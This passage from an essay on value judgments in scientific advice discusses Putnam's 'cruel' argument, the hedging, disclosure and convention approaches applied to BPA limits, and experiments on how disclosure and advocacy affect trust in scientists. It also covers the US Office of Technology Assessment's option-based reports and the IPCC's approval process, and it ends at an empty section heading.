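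This is a serious problem for projections of the distant future, but much less of one for testing a batch of vaccine, because a laboratory can run the same test on thousands of batches and count how often it is wrong. Even for climate models, the argument shows only that priorities influenced the probabilities, not that they made the results more alarming or more reassuring. Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, points out that modellers often choose an approximation because it is easy to program or because a colleague knows how it works. She also suggests reporting coarser estimates. An estimate that the chance of a drought is between 50 and 80 per cent depends less on any single modelling choice than an estimate of 66 per cent.

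### Descriptions that may not split

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, argued that scientists sometimes cannot even state a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Everyone in the debate so far assumes that they always can. His best-known example is the word "cruel". A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is describing the king and explaining the rebellion, but is also condemning the king.

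Putnam argues that the word "cruel" can't be split into a fact, "he caused great suffering", and a judgment, "and that was wrong", because the fact picks out the wrong cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent is cruel even if the victim never feels any pain. Changing the fact to "he caused *needless* suffering" brings back the judgment, because people have to decide which suffering was needed. On this view, only someone who understands why people condemn cruelty can tell what counts as cruel in a new case.

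If Putnam is right, an adviser can't replace every mixed claim with a neutral description and a weight that together mean the same thing. Suppose an inspector reports that staff at a care home treated residents cruelly. The inspector can say that staff locked residents in their rooms for 14 hours and mocked a man who had wet his bed. But no list of such acts will cover every cruel thing staff could do next year, so a regulator who bans only the listed acts will miss some.

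The list is still very useful because a minister who distrusts the inspector's judgment can use it to decide whether "cruel" is fair without a complete definition of the word. Putnam's argument also leaves many other separations intact. A biologist can count Th17 cells without deciding whether an increase is bad, and the Denver experts could have estimated deaths and disabilities separately. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for particular purposes, but he rejected the idea that every statement is either entirely factual or entirely evaluative.

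### Hedge, disclose or follow a rule

Philosophers have proposed three ways to give advice that still contains value judgments like these. BPA is a good test of all three because the agencies' figures are public.

Gregor Betz recommends *hedging*. He thinks scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, however much they fear a mistake. For BPA, EFSA and BfR might jointly report that the tolerable daily intake is between 0.2 and 200 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. European adults take in 100 to 400 nanograms a day, so a regulator would learn that their intake is far above the bottom of the range and close to the top. That is accurate, but it gives the regulator no way to choose a limit. The philosopher Stephen John also objects that a hedged claim is safe only relative to the evidence the scientists chose to review, and that a fully hedged climate assessment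 would be too complicated for policymakers to use without interpreters.

Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott prefer disclosure. If scientists explain which judgments they made, readers can "backtrack" and work out what they would have concluded themselves. Elliott argues in *The dangerous myth of value-free science* that scientists become less trustworthy when they hide the values they use to interpret evidence, for instance in the dispute over mobile phones and cancer. Disclosure works well for EFSA's extra factor of 2. A reader who rejects it can divide the starting dose of 8.2 nanograms by 25 instead of 50, which gives a limit of about 0.33 nanograms. Adult intake is still at least 300 times as high, so the factor hardly matters. A reader who rejects the choice of immune cells has to start again from a different experiment, as BfR did, and few readers could do that.

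John wants scientists to follow a *fixed public convention* because the same report reaches people with opposing priorities, and most of them can't check how its authors weighed the possible errors. If scientists publicly assert only what meets a high standard, and never relax that standard for a good cause, even a suspicious reader has reason to believe them. Toxicologists already use such conventions. The 25 in EFSA's calculation is a standard allowance for differences between animals and people and from one person to another, so the panel did not have to invent it for BPA.

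Conventions also reflect value judgments, and a high standard of evidence can do harm. A rule that only independently confirmed findings count would have excluded the mouse study behind EFSA's 2023 limit. The agency might then have kept its far higher 2015 limit, which would alarm people who want early warnings but please those who think the study is a fluke. The public could at least debate such a rule before knowing which chemicals it would affect, and a legislature could set it using the democratic values that Schroeder favours.

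For BPA, disclosure is the most useful of the three, because the judgments that matter most are few and the rival figures exist. Conventions suit the many smaller choices that nobody has time to list. Hedging is a sensible last resort when scientists can't say which way a judgment pushed the result. But John also worries about disclosure because many people believe good scientists keep values out of their work, and they might trust a scientist who discloses value judgments less than one who stays silent.

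### Experiments on disclosure

In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott, McCright and colleagues tested this worry in two online experiments in September 2015. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants read that scientists disagreed about BPA and then saw the final slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence. In some versions, Spence stated that economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and in others he stated no priority.

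In the first experiment, with 494 people, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In the second, with 482, he called for either stronger or weaker regulation. Participants then rated him from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty, and on how much they trusted him to do things like report all sides of the research. The table shows how much each change in the slide raised or lowered these ratings.

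| Change in the slide | Assessing the evidence: qualities | Assessing the evidence: trust | Recommending a policy: qualities | Recommending a policy: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts economic growth first, compared with no stated value | −0.75 | −0.89 | −0.55 | −1.05 |
| Puts public health first, compared with no stated value | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| Finds harm or wants stronger regulation, compared with the opposite | +1.05 | +1.33 | +1.24 | +1.46 |

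Only the two effects of a public health value in the second experiment were too small to distinguish from chance. Disclosure did not significantly raise ratings in any group, even among people who shared Spence's values. Participants who put public health first gave him lower ratings when he announced the same priority and then found that BPA was harmful, perhaps because they suspected he had found what he wanted to. But some groups had fewer than 100 people after Elliott and colleagues divided participants by their values and Spence's conclusion, and the researchers describe their results as exploratory.

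The philosopher Hicks and the psychologist Lobato repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 American adults. They used the same slides but a different recruitment website and a slightly different rating scale. Disclosure lowered Spence's average rating by only 0.12 points, from about 5.05 to 4.94, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04. The same calculation on the original data gives a drop of 0.52, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.78. The intervals barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the Covid-19 pandemic had accustomed people to scientists who openly put public health first.

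The average effect is small because the two values moved Spence's score in opposite directions. He scored about 4.6 when he put economic growth first and about 5.3 when he put public health first, compared with 5.05 when he stated no value. Once Hicks and Lobato took this difference into account, they found no sign that people gave higher ratings to a scientist who shared their values. Spence's conclusion affected his score more than any disclosure did. He scored 5.47 if he found BPA harmful and 4.48 if he didn't.

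John's worry is therefore partly justified. A toxicologist who admits caring most about economic growth should expect to lose some trust, but one who admits caring most about health probably won't lose much. An earlier experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues also gives some support to disclosure. People trusted scientists less when a persuasive message clashed with what they expected from the speaker, but not when the scientists were open about their motives.

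### Experiments on advocacy

An advocate states a value and also recommends an action. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of, and a Facebook post by, Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate expert. The post had six versions, ranging from a report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a specific policy. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a member of the team reports that participants found Wilson as credible when he urged action on climate change, or limits on emissions from coal plants, as when he only described new evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that this drop was slight.

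This suggests that people react to the policy more than to the act of recommending one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) therefore compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed controversial and uncontroversial solutions in a follow-up, *Controversy matters*. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) reviewed both experiments in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* and conclude that advocacy harms credibility only if the policy is very specific or highly controversial. They also cite surveys in which 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. In that research, advocacy made a scientist seem less objective but no less honest.

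Van Sebille and colleagues ran their own experiment in January 2025 on a much less contentious topic, whether Dutch people should replace the tiles in their gardens with plants. They used Pielke's roles to write two versions of an article by an invented professor, who gave only facts as a science arbiter but also told readers to remove their tiles as an issue advocate. The 996 participants, drawn from a panel that represents Dutch adults, found the advocate more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. The researchers had predicted no difference. But the advocate also mentioned uncertainty and said he had removed the tiles from his own garden, so his candour or personal example may have impressed readers more than his advice did.

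Taking sides in party politics is a greater risk to scientists' credibility. Economists showed 3,700 Americans invented profiles of academics, and readers found the politically neutral ones most credible. Credibility fell steadily as the academics' posts moved further left or right, especially among readers on the other side. Zhang similarly found that supporters of Donald Trump trusted the journal *Nature* less after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Hicks (2023), in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*, points out that neither the endorsement nor the summary that Zhang's participants read breaks the rule that scientists should keep values out of their conclusions. That rule covers how scientists judge a hypothesis, not whom a journal supports in an election. These results are a good reason to avoid endorsing candidates, but they are little help in deciding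 whether to disclose a safety factor.

### What a vignette cannot show

None of these experiments tested the kind of disclosure that would help a client most. Spence announced a national priority in one line of a slide, but he never explained that he had counted a change in immune cells as a harm, or what he would have concluded if he hadn't. People might react very differently to a scientist who gives them the information they need to disagree.

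The experiments also can't settle Pielke's claim that hidden value judgments will make people see scientific advice as mere politics. When Spence kept quiet about his values, nobody in the story exposed them. A journalist, a rival expert or a hostile senator may expose a real scientist who does the same, so the fair comparison is between a scientist who discloses a value and one whose opponents reveal it. Testing that would require adding at least a second expert to the story and probably meeting with the participants a second time. The existing studies mostly measured what people thought of a stranger a few minutes after reading about him.

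Participants' ratings don't show what they would do, either. The Dutch readers found the advocate more credible but were no more likely to feel called to action. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a press release on Kotcher's experiment, quotes Simon Donner warning that the result is not "a green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to people who already distrust scientists. Hicks and Lobato's participants included 574 liberals and 248 conservatives, and Elliott's samples also had more liberals than conservatives. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, a study of 7,800 Americans, found that liberals trust most kinds of scientists more than conservatives do. A sample with few conservatives may therefore miss the people a disclosure would most upset or reassure.

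Even a perfect experiment on trust would not settle whether an adviser should disclose their values. If Spence's wish for economic growth had led him to set aside studies that found harm, readers would have been right to trust him less after he mentioned it. If he had kept the wish secret, he would have kept their trust without deserving it.

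## Presenting options without a recommendation: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Unlike the invented scientists in those experiments, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had to keep the trust of two rival parties for more than twenty years. It usually explained a problem, listed several ways Congress could respond and left Congress to choose, as an honest broker would. In 1993 five of its own staff examined how well it did this and were frank about the faults they found.

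### An agency with twelve overseers

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, quotes Representative Charles Mosher's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. Other members worried that the new office would make policy itself. When one of them objected to the word "policymaking" in a description of OTA's board, the bill's manager promised that the office would have no policymaking powers over Congress.

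The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Committees could request a full study, but individual members could not. OTA had about 130 analysts at the end of 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before it closed in 1995.

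### One assessment from start to finish

*Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), the staff review by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the office's usual procedure and several individual reports. One of these, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), took about 18 months and cost around $500,000. OTA wrote it when no American utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor.

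1. *Request.* A committee asked for a study, and OTA's board had to approve it.
2. *Team and panel.* A project director worked with a few analysts and an advisory panel of outsiders, whom OTA chose to represent a broad range of interests and expertise.
3. *Research.* For the nuclear report, the staff held three workshops, commissioned two studies of public acceptance and met industry executives at a conference.
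4. *Findings.* The team grouped these under six factors that would affect nuclear power's future, such as regulation, construction management and public attitudes. It also set out what investors, utilities, regulators, critics and the public each wanted. They all wanted to avoid major accidents and to see a convincing plan for nuclear waste.
5. *Options.* The team proposed 15 options under four goals: to make reactors cheaper to build, run them better, reduce the risk of accidents and ease public concern. It then combined the options into three strategies, which were to carry on as before, remove a few obstacles to new orders, or give new orders a moderate stimulus.
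6. *Outside review.* Like every full OTA report, this one went through several rounds of comments from outsiders before publication.

The team also estimated how well each strategy would work in four possible futures, which differed in how fast demand for electricity grew and whether the industry solved its own problems. This separated the question of how much the government should help the industry, which is partly a value judgment, from the empirical question of how fast demand would grow. The reviewers admired the attempt but wanted more data to support many of the claims.

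The report based all of its options on the value judgment that the country should keep nuclear power available while it decided whether the benefits outweighed the costs. A member of Congress who wanted the industry to shrink could choose to continue as before, but none of the three strategies was a plan for winding it down.

### Options tied to goals

*Critical Connections* (1990), a report on new communications technology, was much more open about values. It identified five areas where Congress might want to act: fair access, security, compatibility between systems, modernisation, and which authorities should make the decisions. It offered roughly ten options for each. It warned that Congress could not get the best result in all five at once, because making a network more secure, for example, might mean giving fewer people access to it. Readers therefore had to decide what mattered most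 before they could choose among the options.

Within each area, the options ranged from little federal involvement to a good deal. To modernise the network, Congress could get directly involved, offer tax credits or other incentives, or change regulations to encourage private companies to do the work. The report then sorted options by how well they fitted three "visions" of what communication is for:

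- a product that people buy and sell
- a source of economic growth
- a basic service on which society depends.

This turned the advice into a set of conditional findings. A member who saw communication as a basic service could find options that suited that view, and a colleague who preferred the market could find others in the same report. The reviewers saw no sign that OTA was steering readers towards any particular option. But the range of options still reflected its compilers' choices. For instance, security was one of the five areas, but none of the three visions put it first.

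### What the reviewers found

The reviewers read 18 reports that OTA's managers had picked as examples of good policy analysis, so the average OTA report may well have been weaker. The table gives some of their counts.

| What the reviewers found | Reports out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Lapses of objectivity, major or minor, that they considered a problem | 7 |
| Explicit or implicit recommendations | 7 |
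| Little or no analysis of the options | About 8 |
| A comparison between options or strategies | 9 |
| At least one option for a smaller federal role | 3 |

Another chapter of the review puts the lapses at one-third of the reports, which would be six. In the worst case, the arguments were so one-sided or poorly supported that a reader could have accused OTA of outright advocacy. Other reports had subtler faults, such as one that explained how to carry out a policy but not why the policy was worth having.

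The recommendations surprised the reviewers. Many OTA staff believed that the founding act prohibited recommendations, but the reviewers found no such ban in the act, nor any rule against them from the board or a director. The promise that OTA would have no policymaking powers may have encouraged the belief, although advising Congress is very different from having the power to make policy.

Some of these recommendations were hard to spot because OTA had labelled them as options. A report might describe only one course of action, or present one much more favourably than the rest. A former congressional staffer complained that the options in one report were "not really options at all but recommendations hidden under another name".

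The way OTA produced its options made this more likely. To analyse a problem, about half of the 18 teams held workshops and about half reviewed the literature. The most common ways to develop options were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking", and about half the teams used each. Nearly all the project directors said they put more effort into the problem than into the options, and several rushed to finish the options in the last few weeks. Congressional staff disagreed about whether every report needed options, but almost all of them said OTA should analyse any it included. A director who relies on common sense at the last minute will probably think first of options that already seem sensible to them.

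An outside expert complained that OTA typically proposed more federal action and neglected markets and state governments. The reviewers did not investigate whether this was fair. They thought a report for Congress might reasonably concentrate on what the federal government could do, but warned that leaving out the alternatives could look like ideological bias. The complaint deserves more weight than they gave it, because leaving out an option has much the same effect as rejecting it without telling the client why.

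The reviewers advised project directors to become more conscious of the value judgments in their work and to state the basis for any controversial assumption. They also suggested looking for alternatives to federal action and seeking out as many points of view as possible. This advice is sensible, but it depends on directors noticing their own assumptions. The outside reviewers and the advisory panel had not caught every lapse, perhaps because some of them shared the same blind spots.

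The count of seven lapses is only a rough guide. The Office of Technology Assessment's reviewers and four former congressional staffers judged ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses in five. They agreed that two reports had lapses and that two did not, but disagreed about the other six. Random judgments would have agreed on five of the ten on average. "Objectivity" was evidently too vague a standard. People would probably agree more often about specific faults, such as whether a report lists only one course of action.

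### When the evidence is overwhelming

Most of the congressional staff the reviewers consulted thought it risky for OTA to make recommendations. One pointed out that voters can hold Congress to account for its decisions but have no such control over OTA. Former project directors were divided. One thought Congress had little need for another advocacy organisation, while another wanted OTA to be an "agent of change".

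Yet many of the congressional staff also thought that OTA owed Congress a recommendation when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one way of reaching a specified goal. This is a good argument. Suppose that one vaccine prevents 90 per cent of cases and another, with the same cost and side effects, prevents 10 per cent. An adviser who lists both without comment makes the choice look much closer than it is.

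The reviewers called this kind of advice an "empirically based policy prescription", meaning one that rests on data and depends little on the decision-maker's values. They judged that three of the seven reports with recommendations met this standard. In the other four, OTA seemed to favor an option without giving adequate reasons, or left out reasonable alternatives.

One of the three, *Transportation of Hazardous Materials* (1986), called for a national strategy to train firefighters and other local staff to deal with chemical spills. It estimated that $5 million to $7 million a year in federal money, plus $10 million to $15 million from other sources, could pay for adequate help. It also suggested a national licence for truck drivers, with special certification for hazardous loads, and gave no alternative. The reviewers thought the case for these measures was so straightforward that it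 would be hard to argue against them. A similar licence requirement became federal law a few years after the report.

But evidence about training can't show that the federal government should pay for it instead of the states, or how much a safer road is worth. The congressional staff's argument works because it refers to a *specified* goal. An adviser can safely call an option the best if everyone involved shares the goal, or if that option is best under all of their values. Otherwise the adviser can still write, "If Congress wants firefighters in every state to be able to handle a chemical spill, this is clearly the cheapest way to do it." That is as useful as a recommendation to anyone who shares the goal, and it leaves Congress free to choose a different goal.

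### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explained OTA's neutrality as a political strategy for survival. Experts who work for a president serve one person and can gain influence by being loyal, but OTA served committees whose leaders disagreed with one another, and both parties had a say over its budget. If it took sides, it would please some of them and give others a reason to close it. The office learned to be neutral after its early years, when critics suspected it of serving its board chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy.

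The staff review fits this explanation well. One manager told the reviewers that objectivity mattered to OTA because "it is our market niche". A former congressional staffer warned that OTA could lose the support of its board and of the subcommittees that funded it if it faced serious allegations of bias.

This strategy can protect an adviser, because a long list of options with no analysis is unlikely to offend anyone, but it may not help the client much. That might be one reason the reviewers rated the reports an average of 3.8 out of 5 for describing the problem but only 2.8 for the options. A simpler explanation is that most analysts had never worked in Congress and many had no training in policy analysis. Both explanations could be true, and the review can't show which mattered more.

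The strategy preserved OTA's credibility. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington research organisations, that concluded members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible". It also cites a 1990 survey in which half the congressional staff who responded called OTA very useful and none called it not useful. The article argues for reviving OTA, so its evidence may have been chosen to flatter the office. But the staff reviewers, who were looking for faults, also heard no complaints that OTA consistently favoured Democrats or Republicans.

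### Why Congress ended the funding

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress stopped funding OTA the following year. People still disagree about why Congress chose OTA.

- *Duplication.* The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Members had raised the same objection before OTA existed.
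- *Cost.* On this account, OTA was a casualty of a wider campaign to cut spending, and its own performance had little to do with it.
- *Bias.* Some critics thought that OTA's reports were slanted or that it served only a narrow group in Congress. Its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme had angered some Republicans in the 1980s.
- *Slowness.* OTA often took longer to finish a report than Congress took to write a law.

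The first two accounts have the best support, since they match what the office's opponents said at the time. The argument about duplication looks weaker in hindsight, because Congress later paid another agency to build the same kind of expertise. Bias probably mattered to some members, but it doesn't easily explain the closure of an office that both parties found credible. Bimber's theory suggests that the office's neutrality may also have contributed, since an adviser that never takes sides makes few enemies but gives neither party a strong reason to fight for it.

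The complaint about slowness was fair, since the 18 reports took an average of 26 months and a Congress lasts only 24. But an experienced project director wrote *Exploring the Moon and Mars* alone in six or seven months, for about $50,000. The report gave Congress three alternatives to President Bush's plan for sending people to Mars. The reviewers found it useful, although its analysis of the alternatives was brief.

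A report that takes a long time to finish can still be useful later. The reviewers found several reports that contributed to laws passed up to five years after publication. In November 2001, six years after OTA closed, members of Congress cited its 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction at a hearing held after letters containing anthrax had killed several people.

### GAO and the attempts to bring the office back

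Much of this work now falls to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 GAO set up an office for science and technology and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. GAO routinely makes recommendations in its audits, but its technology assessments usually follow OTA's practice of offering policy options, often including the status quo, and state more clearly than OTA did that these are not recommendations.

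Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget left it out. More recently, the Center for Study of Responsive Law (CSRL), an advocacy group that wants the office back, published *FY26 OTA Final Letter* (2025), a letter dated 2 May 2025 that urged the leaders of a House subcommittee to fund OTA for the 2026 fiscal year. Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, reports that lawmakers suggested artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition as subjects for the office. In June, however, the House Appropriations Committee approved a proposal to cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent, according to CSRL's *OTA* page, although the cut would also have needed the Senate's agreement.

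On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a House bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes provisions that respond to several of the old complaints. The new office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. It would answer requests for technical help, even those from individual members, within 14 days. Its board would try to balance the number of formal assessments requested by each party, and its director would report the figures every year.

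Counting requests by party would show whose questions the office answered, but not whether the answers left out options that one side would have wanted, which was the harder problem in 1993. A two-week deadline would also leave little time to analyse options, so the office would still need longer studies for the most disputed questions.

The bill may never get that far. Similar bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023 failed to advance. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that this one specifies no funding and that Congress had only about two months left on its calendar to pass it.

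## The IPCC rule: relevant to policy but not prescriptive

Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change, and it does no research of its own. It answers to 195 governments, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment answered to one legislature. These governments commission the IPCC's reports, nominate many of the authors and approve the summary that most people read. Other advisory bodies, including panels on AI, have since copied the IPCC's promise to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

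### The mandate

The rule comes from the second paragraph of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, which the IPCC (2013) last amended in October 2013. Reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", but they may cover facts relevant to how a particular policy would work, as long as they do so objectively. An author may therefore describe what a carbon tax would cost and who would pay it, but may not argue for or against one. The word "prescriptive" comes not from the principles but from the IPCC's public description of its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

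Neutrality is a stricter standard than avoiding prescription. The UK government's *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop*, a report on a 2023 meeting of about 170 officials, practitioners and IPCC authors, defines prescription as telling people what they should do. A report can avoid doing that and still favour one side through what it measures or leaves out.

Governments have never agreed on where policy relevance ends and prescription begins. In the 1992 climate treaty they promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, which is a mixed term. IPCC authors responded in 2001 with the "burning embers" diagram, whose colours deepen as rising temperatures bring worse effects, and left governments to decide what counted as dangerous. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such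 a judgment came too close to prescription, while other reviewers thought the diagram showed danger starting too late. In 2014 IPCC authors proposed a version that referred to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, and Britain proposed removing its dotted lines to make it look scientifically neutral. But a line labelled "the 2°C target that governments adopted" would only have shown what followed from a choice politicians had already made.

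### How governments approve a report

Governments first agree on an outline. Hicks and Ward explain that the elected scientists who run each working group, known as its bureau, then choose the authors. They choose from lists that governments, observer organisations and the bureau itself draw up, and can add other experts whose publications they know. In a review of its rules, the IPCC (2026) recorded "genuine confusion" about whether each working group's bureau or the IPCC's bureau as a whole has the final say. The choice of authors matters because their backgrounds influence which questions they take seriously.

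Drafts go through three rounds of review, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments. According to an IPCC statement (2010), independent monitors check that the authors respond properly to every comment.

The authors also grade their findings on two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, much like a pedigree score. *Likelihood* expresses probabilities in words: "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Stephen John recommends fixed conventions of this kind, because under them an author who fears warming can't use "likely" more loosely than a colleague who doesn't.

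The scales don't determine what goes into the report. The IPCC's 2007 physical science report left out some high but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that people who govern coasts would want to know about a rise of several metres even if it was improbable. Mahony also cites a later study in which Brysse and colleagues concluded that the IPCC tends to "err on the side of least drama". That caution protects the IPCC's credibility, but a coastal planner might put less value on avoiding false alarms than the IPCC does.

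The procedures, which the IPCC (2011) revised at a session in Kampala, distinguish between *accepting* a text and *approving* it.

| Part of the report | What governments do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Agree on it before the authors start | Topics and chapter titles |
| Chapters | Accept them as a whole | Nothing line by line, though their reviewers comment on drafts |
| Summary for policymakers | Approve it line by line | Wording, figures and what to leave out, as long as the chapters support what remains |

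Authors attend the approval session and can reject wording that their chapters don't support. A government can't add a finding or turn "likely" into "very likely" without evidence. But it can press for the deletion of a true finding, because leaving it out doesn't make the summary contradict the chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, authors may change them only to make minor edits or keep them consistent with the summary.

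Approval normally needs consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. If consensus fails, the principles call for differing views to be recorded, and for differing scientific, technical or socio-economic views to appear in the report where appropriate. Recording differing views would suit many disagreements about values better than deleting the disputed sentence.

Approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, but it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* gives the example of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments approved its summary, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait then blocked official recognition of the report at that year's climate talks, for fear of appearing to endorse the 1.5°C goal.

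### The price of a life in 1995

For the IPCC's second assessment, economists led by David Pearce of University College London reviewed estimates of what climate change would cost in dollars, including the cost of deaths. Economists usually price a death as IDinsight did in Ghana and Kenya, from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Poor people can pay less, so this method puts a lower price on their lives. The figures that became notorious were about $1.5 million for a death in a rich country and $150,000 for a death in a poor one.

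Aubrey Meyer's Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, organised a protest, and India's environment minister rejected the idea that the value of a life should depend on income. Governments failed to agree on the summary in Geneva in July 1995 and finished it in Montreal that October.

How much people would pay for safety is an empirical question, although economists had extrapolated many of the figures for poor countries from research in rich ones. Using those amounts to add up deaths across countries is a value judgment. Suppose climate change kills 10,000 people in rich countries, where each death is valued at $1.5 million, and 90,000 in poor countries, where each is valued at $150,000. The total cost is $28.5 billion. Valuing every death at $1.5 million raises the total to $150 billion, while valuing every death at $150,000 lowers it to $15 billion, so someone who wants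 equal values still has to choose the common value. Equity weighting can also make the values equal. If people in the rich countries earn ten times as much and η is 1, each death in a poor country gets ten times the weight, which cancels the difference in value.

Pearce refused to change the chapter, so the governments added a warning to the summary that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries, and that almost all the studies had given lives in developing countries a lower value. Pearce objected to the summary, but because of the warning, readers learned of a value judgment they could otherwise have missed.

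The approval process helped here more than the rule of neutrality did. The economists could claim to be neutral because they were reporting the published literature, and their critics could reply that the literature was not neutral. Through the approval process, governments whose citizens had been assigned the lower monetary value had a say, and they insisted on disclosure. But the summary did not show how large the damage would have been with equal values, so readers learned that the choice was controversial but not how much it affected the damage estimate.

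### The missing income groups in 2014

In April 2014 the working group on cutting emissions took its draft summary to Berlin for approval. Several figures grouped countries by World Bank income level and showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries, which then included China. Some governments, including Saudi Arabia, objected, and the figures were removed from the summary but kept in the underlying report.

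The objectors were thinking about the next climate treaty, which governments were due to conclude in Paris in 2015. The 1992 treaty had put heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Sorting countries by income might suggest giving more duties to those that had grown richer since 1992.

Someone could accept the emissions data and still see a value judgment in the figures. Suppose the rich group has 1 billion people and emits 13 billion tonnes a year, while the upper-middle group has 2.4 billion people and emits 18 billion. The upper-middle group emits more in total but less per person, at 7.5 tonnes compared with 13. Adding up emissions since 1850 would make the rich group look worse still, and so would counting the emissions from imported goods against the people who buy them. All of these are findings, but a summary that shows only one of them gives readers a particular idea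 of who should act.

The rule helped less than it had in 1995. The session had found a value judgment in what the authors might have considered a routine choice of categories, but it responded by deleting information. The summary still showed global emissions by gas and by economic sector, but readers could no longer see which groups of countries they came from. A better remedy would have been to show the same data by income, by region, by treaty category and per person, and to note who preferred which. The principle about recording differing views also supports this approach.

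Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also cut most of the summary's text on that subject. He saw a conflict of interest in asking climate negotiators to approve an assessment of their own negotiations. But three of the report's other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, stressed that any way of presenting such data has political implications. Both points seem right to the extent that governments are good at noticing whom a figure harms but have little reason to replace it with a fairer one.

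### Mapping pathways and their values

Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist, co-chaired the working group that produced the 2014 report. In 2015 he and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed that assessors should work as map-makers. They rejected a strict division of labour in which politicians set a goal and experts find the best way to reach it. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argued that people can't judge a goal until they know what reaching it would involve. Their alternative works roughly as follows:

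1. Assessors identify the rival goals in a dispute and the values behind them, with help from the people affected.
2. They describe several pathways, each with its own goal, policies and assumptions about what matters.
3. They trace the consequences of each pathway, including side effects and uncertainties.
4. Policymakers and the public reconsider their goals as well as their policies in the light of those consequences.
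5. After a policy has taken effect, assessors study what happened and redraw the map.

Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 1.5°C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest pathway in a model might involve growing crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them. A map of the options would also show that these crops take up farmland and raise food prices. The government might then accept slightly more warming, pay for nuclear power instead, or decide that the original goal is worth the higher food prices. Under a strict division of labor, the experts would treat 1.5°C as fixed and might never mention that meeting this goal would raise food prices.

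The difference is more philosophical than practical. A pathway presented with its value assumptions is a conditional finding, and an adviser who separates values from findings can also let clients change their settings after seeing the results. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that facts and values are entangled, so they don't expect a map to be free of values even after its makers have labelled the obvious ones. An advantage of a strict division is that voters know who is responsible for the goal.

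Mapping has the same weakness as any list of options, because someone chooses what to include. Critics complained that many pathways in the 2014 report relied on a largely speculative method, burying carbon dioxide from energy crops. Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden suspected modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still achievable. Mahony reports that Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen think the IPCC became a "corridor-maker" by narrowing the possible routes to a few that look authoritative. Some countries have since included this method of carbon burial in their official scenarios.

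The models also look for low-cost pathways within a growing economy, so pathways without growth have been scarce, though modellers have begun to explore some. The IPCC could include these without endorsing them, as it did with energy crops, and doing so would let readers who doubt the value of growth use its assessment.

### Havstad and Brown's objections

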